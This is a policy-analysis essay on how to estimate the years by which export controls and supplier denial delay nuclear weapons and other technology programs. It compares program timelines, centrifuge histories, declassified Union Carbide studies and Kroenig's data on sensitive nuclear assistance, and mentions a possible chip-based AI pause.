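# Estimating how many years supplier denial delays weapons and technology programs

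## What a year of delay means and why it cannot be observed

Supplier denial occurs when the states or firms that make a technology refuse to let a given country have it. A government may turn down an export licence, embargo a class of goods, or press a foreign manufacturer to cancel a sale. Western governments have used such refusals in peacetime since the late 1940s, against conventional weapons, nuclear, missile and computing programs, and one of the usual justifications is the time they gain. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* states that the Cold War controls were meant to "prevent or delay" improvements in the military capabilities of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Prevention is fairly easy to recognise, but delay is a number of years that nobody can measure directly.

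Suppliers mostly coordinate their refusals in groups, because a buyer refused by one seller can otherwise go to another. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, kept computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery, among much else, from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares CoCom with today's controls on China, describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" between the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 participating governments, sets conditions for nuclear exports. It first met after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which showed that technology sold for peaceful purposes could be used for other purposes. The Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR, which the G7 countries formed in 1987 and which now has 35 members, concentrates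 on rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. None of these groups is based on a treaty. Each government issues or refuses its own licences, so a group's "denial" is a collection of national decisions that may differ.

Much of the evidence on delay comes from nuclear weapons programs, where the difficult thing to buy is usually the means of making bomb material. One way to make it is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 above the 0.72 per cent found in natural uranium (International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, 2023). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, or NTI, gives more than 90 per cent as the usual definition of weapon-grade uranium and about 25 kilograms as the amount for a first-generation weapon. The other way is reprocessing, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* defines as the chemical separation of fissionable uranium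 and plutonium from irradiated fuel, meaning fuel that has been used in a reactor. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, holds that no state could build its own weapon without either an enrichment capability or a large reactor with a reprocessing plant. Suppliers therefore guard these plants with particular care, and help in building them is a large part of what scholars call sensitive nuclear assistance.

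### Two dates, one of them missing

The delay that a denial causes is the difference between two dates:

D = T(denied) − T(supplied)

T(denied) is the date a program reached some milestone, such as a first nuclear test, without the goods. T(supplied) is the counterfactual date on which it would have reached the same milestone with them.

A hypothetical state starts a weapons program in 1970 and tries to buy a reprocessing plant, but the sellers refuse in 1974. Its engineers build their own plant, have enough plutonium by 1986, and test a device in 1988. T(denied) is 1988, and foreign seismographs will confirm it. Suppose the foreign plant would have yielded the plutonium by 1980. One analyst allows two more years for assembly, which puts the test in 1982 and the delay at six years. A second analyst discovers that the weapon designers had no workable design until 1987. The plutonium would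 then have gone unused for seven years, the test could have come in 1987 at the earliest, and the refusal delayed the program by only one year. A third analyst objects that the designers took their time because they knew no plutonium was coming and would otherwise have worked faster, which moves the estimate back towards six years.

All three accept every recorded fact about the program, but they disagree about what would have held it up next. This matters because a missing item delays a program only for the time that everything else would have been ready and waiting for it. Better archives can narrow the disagreement by showing how far along the designers were and what they were told to expect, but they cannot record when a test would have happened if the supplier had not refused. D can even be negative, because a refusal can speed up a program by turning a half-hearted purchase into a national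 priority.

The size of D matters more now that there are proposals for a chip-based pause, in which governments would halt or cap the training of the most advanced AI systems by controlling who can obtain and use advanced AI chips. Some states might stay outside such an agreement. Its enforcers would need to know how long denial would delay those states, because a pause that holds back its members for longer than it holds back outsiders would let the outsiders take the lead. The existing American controls on chip exports to China suggest that delay is the right thing to estimate. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes the historian Chris Miller's view that even the most effective controls can only "throw sand in the gears". The same study predicts that technology controls will weaken over time as targets adapt. If so, the tenth year of a denial adds less delay than the first, and a single figure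 for "the delay" would not show that decline.

### Start date, milestone and scope

A program's start date cancels out of the definition of D, because the program starts on the same day with or without the goods. But the start date does affect D when an analyst estimates T(supplied) by adding a normal program length to it. A five-year error in the start date then produces a five-year error in D.

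Errors of that size are quite possible. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, date a program from the year in which a state's highest decision maker authorised it or, for secret programs, from the year in which nuclear activity noticeably increased. They place North Korea's start between 1980 and 1982 and settle on 1982. Their entry for Yugoslavia gives 1948 in the heading but 1953 in the explanation below it. Scholars also disagree about which states had programs. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts seventeen states that launched one, compared with twenty-one on Jo and Gartzke's earlier list, presumably because his criteria for a weapons program are stricter. He also explains where his dates differ from those of other scholars.

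India shows how much the choice of dates can change the result. Prime Minister Shastri authorised work on a nuclear explosive in late 1964, Indira Gandhi cancelled it in 1966, and she authorised a new project in 1972. An explosion followed in 1974. Jo and Gartzke nonetheless count India as possessing weapons only from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, points to the tests of May 1998, after which India still needed at least a year's work before it could credibly claim a usable force.

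| Milestone | Years from the 1964 start | Years from the 1972 start |
|---|---|---|
| First explosion, 1974 | 10 | 2 |
| Components ready for assembly, 1988 | 24 | 16 |
| Tests of 1998 | 34 | 26 |

Suppose, for illustration, that a well-supplied program needs twelve years to have components ready. India was then twelve years late in 1988 if the count starts in 1964, but only four years late if it starts in 1972.

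Hymans's article examines when a state becomes a nuclear weapon state, which is the end point of this measurement. The traditional answer was the first test. Many analysts now use an earlier point, when a state has accumulated a "significant quantity" of bomb material, roughly enough for one weapon. Hymans argues that this newer marker misled American intelligence about North Korea. A November 1993 National Intelligence Estimate gave a better than even chance that the country already had one or two weapons. Its first test came thirteen years later, in October 2006, and yielded less than one kiloton, so poor a result that Hymans still classed the country as a non-nuclear state. The earlier marker is also much harder to date. Hymans cites reports that documents North Korea handed over in 2008 showed no plutonium leaving its Yongbyon reactor before 1992. Sagan, writing in the same year as Hymans,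 treats the removal of plutonium-bearing fuel rods between 1989 and 1991 as an established IAEA finding.

A test is hard to dispute as the marker of a program's end, but it doesn't work for Israel, which has apparently never carried one out and so would count as still running its program. Jo and Gartzke instead look for components ready to assemble, and they date the end of the Israeli program to 1966.

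The length of a delay also depends on which weapon a state wants. Outsiders often say that Japan could have a nuclear weapon in six months to a year. Sagan reports that an internal Japanese government study estimated three to five years, because it assumed a breeder reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and a prototype warhead small enough to fit on a missile. Both estimates could be right if they refer to different weapons. A refusal to sell missile guidance might greatly delay the missile warhead without delaying a crude device at all.

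The last choice is which goods are denied, by which sellers, and from what year. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to the 1974 explosion, so its refusals can only have delayed what came later. "Supplied" must also be defined, since it could mean one plant alone or the plant with training, spare parts and a decade of visiting engineers. According to Sagan, every state that has built nuclear weapons had some help from others, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which drew on German scientists, scientists from allied countries and spies. There is therefore no historical example of a nuclear weapons program under complete denial, and D always compares a "denied" program that had some supply with one that had more.

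### Prevention, cost, lag and domestic slowness

When a state gives up, T(denied) does not exist and D is undefined. Jo and Gartzke date Taiwan's program from 1967 to 1976, the year Taiwan promised under foreign pressure not to buy or build reprocessing facilities. This is a case of prevention, and recording it as a delay of nine years or of zero would be wrong. Egypt is more awkward because Jo and Gartzke leave it off their list of programs. Their reason is that its ambitions came to nothing once it failed to acquire the large reactors it needed for plutonium. A study of delay that uses such a list will miss a country where lack of supply may have had its greatest possible effect.

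Denial can also raise a state's costs without delaying its program. The National Academies observed that the denial strategy forced the Soviet Union to commit substantial resources to military research, including dead ends it could have skipped by copying finished Western work. A rich or determined government may spend enough to reach its milestone on the original date. D is then zero for that program, though the program may have taken engineers from another project.

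A lag is the time by which one country trails another at a given moment, whatever the cause. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1986 CIA report that put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind the American one. The CIA thought export controls were only "possibly" a factor and blamed Soviet production and management more. If we assume that the Soviet Union could not have overtaken the United States even with free access to Western equipment, the controls delayed it by at most the full eight or nine years, but the lag is equally consistent with any shorter delay or none.

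Poor management matters to D because it would have slowed the supplied program as well. Merton, an American diplomat, gives the example of the 4,000 photocopiers that Xerox sold to the Soviet Union. Many were still unused years later, and a 1975 survey found that 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied designs by hand on tracing paper. Refusing to sell those machines would have delayed very little. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet economy in general had more trouble absorbing and spreading technology than obtaining it. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, reported in 1979 that most observers believed Western technology had helped the Soviet military, but that there was, in words Merton quotes, "no agreement on the degree or significance" of the help. Without knowing how much the supplied goods had helped, nobody could estimate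 how much difference the refused goods would have made.

A government can move slowly by choice as well as for lack of competence. Jo and Gartzke write that India "refrained" from possessing weapons after 1974, so the fourteen years to 1988 cannot all be attributed to foreign suppliers. Sagan writes that President Nasser gave Egypt's nuclear effort little money or priority, partly because its head was an ally of his chief rival, while Jo and Gartzke stress Egypt's lack of reactors. Either obstacle could have been enough to stop the program, and if each was enough on its own, selling Egypt a reactor would not have saved it.

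### Borrowing the missing date from other programs

T(supplied) cannot be observed for a program that was denied supplies. Estimating it from how long supplied states took works only if the two groups of states were otherwise alike, and they were not, because suppliers choose whom to refuse. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that almost all the licence refusals by its participants have concerned countries with nuclear programs outside international inspection. Those countries are the most likely to want a bomb. They may try harder than approved customers, which would make denial look less effective than it is, or they may be poorer and more isolated, which would make it look more effective. It is hard to know in advance which way this selection problem biases the estimate.

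Many programs also have no finishing date. Of the twenty-one on Jo and Gartzke's list, ten had ended without a weapon and two were still running without one when they compiled it. Sweden worked on a weapon from 1946 to 1969 without finishing, so at the pace it chose, it needed more than twenty-three years. Statisticians call such a case censored. Averaging only the nine successes leaves Sweden out and makes programs look faster than they are. Entering Sweden as a program of exactly twenty-three years also understates the time it needed. If denial slowed some of the unfinished programs until their governments lost interest, leaving them out removes some of the longest delays.

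A state that cannot buy an item may smuggle it, find another seller, take a different technical route or make it at home. T(denied), the date that analysts can observe, already includes the effect of any such substitution. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules in 1992 after learning that a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought ordinary industrial equipment outside the rules and used it to build equipment that the rules covered. The group does not name the state, though the description fits Iraq, whose covert program came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. In such a case the delay depends on how long the workaround took. If a state needs eight years to develop a machine alone but can assemble one from unlisted parts in three, an analyst who knows only about the official refusal will overstate the delay by up to five years.

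## Comparing the timelines of weapons programs

One way to estimate when a program would have finished if suppliers had not denied it is to look at how long other programs took. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans measured how long seventeen countries spent on what he regards as dedicated attempts to build a bomb. He counts from the top leadership's decision to pursue the weapon to the first successful test, or to the year when a country fielded weapons without testing them, as he believes Israel and Pakistan did. If a government gave up, he counts to the point when it did so.

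Most of the dates come from an earlier list by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. Hymans warns that all such lists are "quite unreliable" and made four changes to this one. He dropped Argentina, which in his view never had a weapons project, and added Syria, whose project became known only in 2007. He moved Yugoslavia from "exploring" the bomb to "pursuing" it, and he dated North Korea's success to 2009 because he counts its 2006 test as a failure.

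| Country | Start | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | Success |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | Success |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | 6 | Success |
| France | 1954 | 6 | Success |
| China | 1955 | 9 | Success |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | Success |
| India | 1964 | 10 | Success |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Success |
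| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Success |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Success |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 | Open when Hymans wrote |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned |

All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking an average of 7.6 years, which Hymans gives as about seven. Only three of the ten that began in 1970 or later succeeded, and those three took an average of 17.3 years.

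Most experts had expected nuclear weapons to become easier to build. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years building a bomb was "not going to be difficult", even for fairly non-industrial countries. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear weapons establishment, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised society could build one in under three years.

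The slowdown roughly coincides with the tightening of nuclear supply after India's 1974 explosion. However, the individual cases do not support treating the ten-year difference between seven and seventeen years as the delay caused by denial.

### Averages from very few countries

The later average comes from three countries, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. Without North Korea, it falls from 17.3 to 11.5 years. Counting North Korea's 2006 test as a success would shorten its time from 29 to 26 years and lower the average to 16.3. Israel is the doubtful entry in the earlier group. Its fifteen years run to 1973, but Jo and Gartzke say it finished in 1966. If its first bomb dates from 1967, its time drops to nine years and the early average to 6.7.

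Chance could fairly easily produce the gap between these averages. Of the 120 ways to pick three of the ten completion times, eight (about 7 per cent) give an average of 17.3 years or more. Without North Korea, the figure is 22 per cent.

The fall in the success rate is much harder to attribute to chance. All seven early projects succeeded, which would happen only about six times in a thousand if the ten successes were distributed at random among the seventeen projects.

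Averages of successful projects also leave out the years spent on unsuccessful ones, which is the censoring problem again. A crude remedy is to divide the total years that all projects ran by the number of successes. The early group ran for 53 project-years and produced seven successes, or one every 7.6 years. The later group ran for 159 project-years and produced three, or one every 53. Libya and Iran account for more than a third of those 159 years, but without them the figure is still 33 years per success. The calculation treats a year of Libyan effort as equal to a year of South African effort, so it is unsuitable for predicting a particular country's progress. It does show that the slowdown is larger than the averages of successes suggest.

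The list may also make early programs look more successful than they were. Hymans leaves out countries that only "dipped their toes in the water", and his examples include Nazi Germany, Switzerland and Sweden, none of which got a bomb. He suspects that Singh and Way classed Yugoslavia as only exploring because its project failed. If they treated other early failures the same way, the perfect record before 1970 is partly a result of how they classified programs. Jo and Gartzke do count Sweden, and adding its 23 years raises the early figure to about eleven project-years per success, which is still only a fifth of the later figure. So something did change around 1970, but these figures cannot show whether it was supply.

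### Programs with help and programs without

Examining the effect of supply requires comparing countries that received it with those that did not. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has coded which states received sensitive nuclear assistance. Among the countries whose projects succeeded, China, Israel and Pakistan received it early, and their projects took an average of 14 years. By his coding, the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, India and South Africa did not receive it, and their projects averaged 5.7 years. North Korea fits neither group well because its help came late in the project. Including it with the unassisted countries raises their average to 9 years, still well below 14.

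The gap of about eight years between helped and unhelped programs reflects which countries sought help, and does not show that help slows a program down. Four of the six unhelped countries were major industrial powers that could build their own reactors and separation plants. China, Israel and Pakistan looked abroad largely because they could not easily do so. To estimate the effect of help, their timelines should be compared with how long the same three countries would have taken alone.

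A project's length also affects whether it gets help. The American project lasted three years, which left little opportunity for anyone to help it, whereas a project that lasts fifteen years has much more time to find a supplier. Long projects therefore tend to end up in the helped group even if the help sped them up.

The averages also depend on the choice of milestone. For Israel and Pakistan, two of the three countries that had help, Hymans counts to the year they allegedly had working but untested weapons, which is harder to date than an explosion. Dating Israel's bomb to 1967 lowers the average for the helped countries from 14 years to 12.

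China and India make a closer pair, since both were poor and began before 1970. China, with Soviet help, took nine years, and India took ten. But India must have saved time by starting with separated plutonium, which Hymans says no other country on his list had, and lost time between 1966 and 1972, when it had no authorised explosives project. The one-year difference is therefore consistent with Soviet help having had a large effect or none at all.

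The "unhelped" countries also had some help. Kroenig's category covers weapon designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing, but leaves out reactors, ordinary training and anything obtained by spying. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, names India among the countries whose weapons programs drew on technology from other states, in a chapter of Sokolski's collection on civil nuclear power and proliferation, *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014).

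Including failed projects changes the comparison. Among the failures, Brazil, Iraq and Iran received foreign help with enrichment or reprocessing. South Korea, Yugoslavia and Syria count as unhelped, although North Korea apparently supplied Syria with a whole reactor. Three of six helped projects then succeeded, compared with six of nine unhelped ones, so help still looks slightly harmful. But five of the six unhelped successes began before 1970, when every project on the list succeeded. Among projects that began later, one of four succeeded in each group, Pakistan's with help and South Africa's without. Of the two countries whose help came late, Libya failed and North Korea succeeded.

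In this rough like-for-like comparison, countries that received help no longer appear to succeed less often than those that didn't. They don't appear to succeed more often either, but four countries in each group are too few to show a benefit. The eight-year difference among the successful programs is a difference between great powers in the 1940s and 1950s and everyone else.

### Bad management or scarce supplies

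In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans explains the slowdown mainly by how governments treat their scientists. He starts by observing that most early projects took place in developed countries and most later ones in developing countries. Developed states usually have what the sociologist Max Weber called legal-rational institutions, in which rules and habit discourage politicians from interfering in technical decisions. Many developing states are "neopatrimonial", meaning a leader rules through personal loyalty and the bureaucracy expects him to interfere.

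In a state of the second kind, according to Hymans, the leader sets impossible deadlines, promotes loyal people over competent ones and changes the technical plan when progress stalls. The scientists stop reporting problems and lose their commitment to the project. A leader who badly wants the bomb interferes more, so stronger political will can slow the project.

Hymans rejects several simpler explanations. Poverty does not fit the record, because the countries that failed had a higher average income per head at the start than those that succeeded. Lack of nuclear experience does not fit either, because the first three nuclear powers had almost none, while most of the later countries had run a research reactor for years. The choice of bomb material also seems to matter little, because six countries first succeeded with plutonium and three with enriched uranium, not counting the United States,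 which produced both at almost the same time.

China is the hard case for this theory because Mao's government was far from rule-bound. Hymans answers that the head of the bomb project, General Nie Rongzhen, protected his experts from politics and finished three years ahead of the original target. This is plausible, but historians tend to find such explanations once they know that a project succeeded. China's nuclear submarine project is better evidence. It was still unfinished when the Cultural Revolution began in 1966 and political campaigners sent scientists to work on farms, and Hymans reports that it suffered badly. He thinks the bomb project would have suffered in the same way if the bomb had not been ready by 1964.

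Hymans argues that strong export controls cannot have caused the slowdown in weapons programs, because it was already visible in the 1970s and 1980s. Everyone agrees, he writes, that inspections and export bans were "quite feeble" until the early 1990s. Western intelligence and international inspectors missed most of Iraq's large project until after the 1991 war. In "Botching the Bomb" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2012), he puts the gap between the slowdown and strong controls at twenty years or more, though he grants that nonproliferation efforts, including controls, explain part of the slowdown.

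If Hymans is right about management, supplier denial causes little delay. Libya's experience supports this reading. Libya bought everything that the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan offered, and Hymans reports that inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates. Refusing to sell Libya those items would not have delayed its program.

The best reply in defense of controls is that a refusal can do damage long before controls are well enforced. A country needs only a few items that are really difficult to make, and in the 1970s few firms could supply them. Kemp is critical of export controls, but he writes in his chapter in Sokolski's volume that the informal norm against reprocessing in that decade stopped several countries from completing plants. He also credits diplomatic pressure with ending the weapons efforts of South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea is one of the six failures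 on Hymans's list. Syria is another, and the 2007 Israeli air strike is a more obvious cause of its failure than bad management. That leaves the management theory with four failures to explain.

Hymans's evidence that controls were feeble is also weaker than it looks. The surprise over Iraq shows that outsiders could not see what the country was doing, but it does not show that Iraq could buy what it wanted. Hymans himself writes that the Iraqi project became "abjectly dependent on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers". A buyer who could shop openly would not have needed such suppliers. Some of what looks like Iraqi incompetence may therefore have resulted from buying in secret.

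The two explanations can reinforce each other. In an interview with MIT News, *3 Questions* (2014), Kemp said that technology barriers can "exacerbate" the internal weaknesses of states such as Libya and possibly Iraq. When a supplier refuses to sell a machine, a well-run laboratory builds its own, while a badly run one may respond with a purge and a change of plan, and make no progress for another two years. If so, denial delays weak programs more than strong ones, and no single number of years applies to both.

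Hymans's seventeen cases cannot settle the argument, because after about 1970 the countries seeking bombs were mostly poorer and worse governed, and suppliers were also becoming more careful. South Africa, the main exception, began in 1974 and finished in five years, faster than France or Britain, which shows that a capable state could still move quickly after suppliers became wary. Hymans seems to me to have the stronger argument about Libya, where goods arrived but did not help. His argument is weaker for countries such as South Korea, where the crucial plant never arrived.

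### How long a centrifuge takes without help

Comparing whole weapons programs mixes reactors, bomb designs, politics and wars. Kemp instead compared how countries acquired one machine, the gas centrifuge, a tube that spins uranium gas at very high speed so that the heavier atoms move towards the wall and the lighter uranium-235 can be drawn off. Engineers connect many centrifuges into a "cascade", in which each stage enriches the gas a little further.

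Before the centrifuge, states enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which only those with large nuclear programs managed. According to Kemp's journal article, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, and Kemp estimated in 2014 that it might cost as little as $20 million.

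Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concluded from the history of twenty countries that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or goods that exporters could control. His chapter in Sokolski's volume reports that seventeen of the twenty countries began with small, simple machines, and that fourteen developed them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. It also reports that programs with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to reach a basic design ready for mass production.

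The American and British centrifuge programs both began in 1960, each with at most fifteen technical staff and the sort of equipment found in a college machine shop. Each had a design ready for mass production in about fifteen months. Australia's program was the slowest of the independent ones, taking almost six years to reach a working cascade, which is a later milestone than a finished design. It also started with only three people and never had more than six. Israel, France, China, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil also started their own programs between about 1960 and 1979.

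Export controls could block little of what a centrifuge program needed. The most restricted parts were the strong, light materials for the spinning tube and the electrical drives that set its speed. Exporters needed permission to sell tubes already formed for centrifuges, but not the unformed material. The British team used hi-fi amplifiers for the drives. North Korea may also have got around the restrictions. MIT News reported that a study of public sources by Kemp and the security consultant Joshua Pollack suggested the country could make centrifuges and related equipment itself.

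Whether these programs had no foreign help depends on what counts as help. Nearly all of them worked from the same published reports by Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had helped develop the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner of war. The US government brought him to the University of Virginia in 1958 to reproduce the centrifuge and then released his results. By the time the government tried to make the technology secret, the reports were in libraries around the world. Kemp also notes that the United States deliberately passed the technology to the British in 1960, so one of his two fastest programs had a government supplier.

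The 25 months are best understood as the time a program takes when a workable design is already public. Such a design has been public since 1960, so refusing to supply a basic one today would delay a competent state by about two years at most, and by less if other parts of its program were not ready anyway.

Kemp's assumption about competence is doubtful. He infers that centrifuge technology is within reach of "many or most" developing countries, but his sample is thinnest for those countries. Half of his twenty countries were industrial states such as Japan, Sweden and West Germany. He also chose countries that had acquired centrifuges, so his average leaves out any government that tried and gave up before it had a machine. He accepts that some states cannot organise a research program but thinks they are few, whereas Hymans thinks they are typical of the states that have recently sought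 the bomb. Both doubt that controls did much, Kemp because he thinks the work is easy and Hymans because he thinks it is hard in a way that supplies cannot fix.

Kemp also questions whether foreign help sped programs up. Khan had stolen drawings of an advanced European centrifuge, and they were incomplete. Kemp believes that they probably slowed Pakistan down, compared with building a simple machine of its own, and that Khan then sold the same trouble to Iran and Libya. Only Iraq and South Africa, in his judgment, got help good enough to bring forward the date of a useful centrifuge capability, and it came from experienced German engineers. (South Africa made its bomb uranium by a different process, so even there the help did not hasten the bomb.)

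Part of his evidence on Pakistan comes from the program's former head and its chief scientist, who may prefer to credit their own engineers. Still, his argument exposes a weakness in the comparison of helped and unhelped programs. The comparison counts misleading blueprints and a finished factory as the same kind of help, yet refusing to supply the blueprints could have sped the program up.

### From a first machine to a working plant

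Once a design is ready for mass production, a country must still build the machines and enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Kemp estimates that producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year would require about 5,000 simple machines, which a small workshop could build in a year at twenty a day. He considers manufacturing a larger task than design but technically easier, and notes that the British hired unskilled workers, including milkmen, to assemble parts. If everything went to plan, 25 months of design, a year of manufacture and a year of enrichment would take about four years in total.

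The secret American studies that Kemp cites in his support give longer times. In *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (1960), Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge plant, sorted countries into three classes by industrial development. It estimated that the most industrial class would need five years, the middle one six and a half, and the least developed eight. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), which published the study, the company thought building a small secret plant would "not be too difficult". In its covering letter, *Transmittal of Centrifuge Study* (1960), however, Union Carbide disclaimed any "special qualifications" for translating American requirements into those of foreign nations.

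Four years later, the company's study *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964) gave higher estimates. By then, the company's own engineers had spent fifteen months building and running a cascade.

| Class, with examples | Years without US know-how | Years with US know-how | Of which building the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: Sweden, Japan, West Germany | 8 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Y: Brazil, India, Israel | 9 | 7 | 3.6 |
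| Z: Egypt, Peru, Pakistan | Not possible alone | 9 | 4.8 |

The totals come from a summary that the National Security Archive also published. The last column comes from Levin and colleagues and assumes a plant making 50 kilograms a year with a machine the Americans had already built. A class X country would need no outside help. A class Y country would probably have to import some equipment. A class Z country would need foreign advisers and would have to buy finished centrifuges and almost everything that went with them.

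In the first two columns, analysts estimate delay directly, which is rare. They estimated that keeping American know-how secret would delay Sweden by three years and India by two, and would stop Egypt altogether unless someone else helped. The study recommended continued secrecy and export controls on advanced machines and critical components, because releasing the information would shorten the time that other countries needed. Kemp uses these studies as evidence that controls cannot hold, and says that secret British studies also support him. But in 1964 the American experts thought that controls would delay capable states by a few years and weak ones perhaps by much longer.

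The exact figures are too uncertain to rely on heavily. It is odd that a more industrial country should lose more time from secrecy than a less industrial one, and the estimate for class X changed from five years to eight between the two studies. The division of the work seems more reliable. In all three classes, building the plant takes about half of the time needed with American know-how. For class X the other half is 2.4 years, close to Kemp's average of 25 months for developing a machine. His figure therefore agrees quite well with the first half of the job in an industrial country, but it doesn't include the time needed to build the plant.

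Part of the difficulty is making the centrifuges work together. The 1960 study found no sign that anyone had successfully run even two connected centrifuges, and it estimated that solving the problems of connecting large numbers of them would be an important part of the time required. Union Carbide solved these problems in fifteen months, but it had the resources of Oak Ridge.

Kemp's account also understates a drawback of the simple machine. Levin and colleagues doubted that anyone would use Zippe's original design for a weapons plant, because it would take too many machines and too much money. American copies each produced 0.34 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Kemp credits an early German version with about 0.9, which fits his estimate of 5,000 machines. At the American rate, the plant would need about 13,000.

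The two cost estimates are even further apart. The 1964 study priced a class Z plant at $43.5 million, or over $300 million at the rate Kemp uses to convert old prices. Kemp's own estimate is $20 million. The 1964 plant was twice as large and included facilities for preparing the gas and shaping the metal, but that can hardly explain a fifteenfold difference. Either manufacturing has become much cheaper, as Kemp argues, or his estimate is optimistic.

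In actual programs, it has taken years to go from a centrifuge design to a working plant. Kemp writes that the Soviet Union perfected its basic centrifuge in 1953 and opened its first plant in 1957, four years later. Pakistan, which the 1964 study rated as incapable of doing this alone, had Khan's stolen drawings in 1975 and enough capacity for a bomb every two years by about 1983. That took about eight years, close to the nine the study estimated for a class Z country with foreign help.

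Iran took far longer. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987. Iran ran small tests with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002, and began testing its first complete cascade, of 164 machines, in April 2006. Nineteen years after the first delivery, it had about 3 per cent of the machines in Kemp's hypothetical plant and had made only minute quantities of low-enriched uranium.

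Not all of those years count against Kemp's view. Iran suspended enrichment under diplomatic pressure from late 2003 to early 2006, and it had bought Khan's troublesome design when it might have built a simpler one. But even the twelve years from the first delivery to the first reported test are about six times his average, although Iran had oil money, trained engineers and foreign parts. Hymans would blame the way Iran managed the program. A defender of controls would point out that Iran depended on Khan because legitimate suppliers refused to sell to it. Kemp's own explanation, that Iran chose a bad machine, partly supports this argument, since a country free to buy from an established European manufacturer would have had no reason to deal with Khan.

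Controls may also matter more for advanced centrifuges than for basic ones. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp does not want to abolish export restrictions, because they still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other routes to the bomb. A state limited to basic centrifuges needs more of them and more time to make them, even if no single part is hard to get. Blocking the sale of poor centrifuges gains very little. In 1954 the United States stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, but according to the National Security Archive (2015), their capacity was so small that they would have needed many years to produce enough uranium for one bomb.

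## Statistical studies of sensitive nuclear assistance

The countries that have tried to build nuclear weapons are too few and too different for a comparison of their timelines to isolate the effect of foreign help. Statistical studies try to overcome this by including states that never built a bomb and adjusting for differences in wealth, industry and enemies. Early studies left out foreign help. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, added it and found that states that had received sensitive nuclear assistance were several times more likely to acquire nuclear weapons in any given year. Converting that difference in likelihood into a number of years requires several further assumptions.

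### What counts as help

Kroenig defines sensitive nuclear assistance as a capable supplier state's help with weapon designs, weapons-grade material, or enrichment or reprocessing plants. Key plant parts also count, such as centrifuges and "hot cells", the shielded rooms in which technicians handle radioactive material by remote control. The category excludes reactors, uranium mining, fuel services, bombers and missiles.

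He required at least two sources for each case and found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000.

| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Kind of help | First weapon by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | 1990 |
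| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | None |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | None |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | None |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | None |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | None |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | None |

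Once a state has received any such help, however little, Kroenig always counts it as helped. Soviet help to China ended in 1960, but he still counts China as helped when it tested a bomb in 1964.

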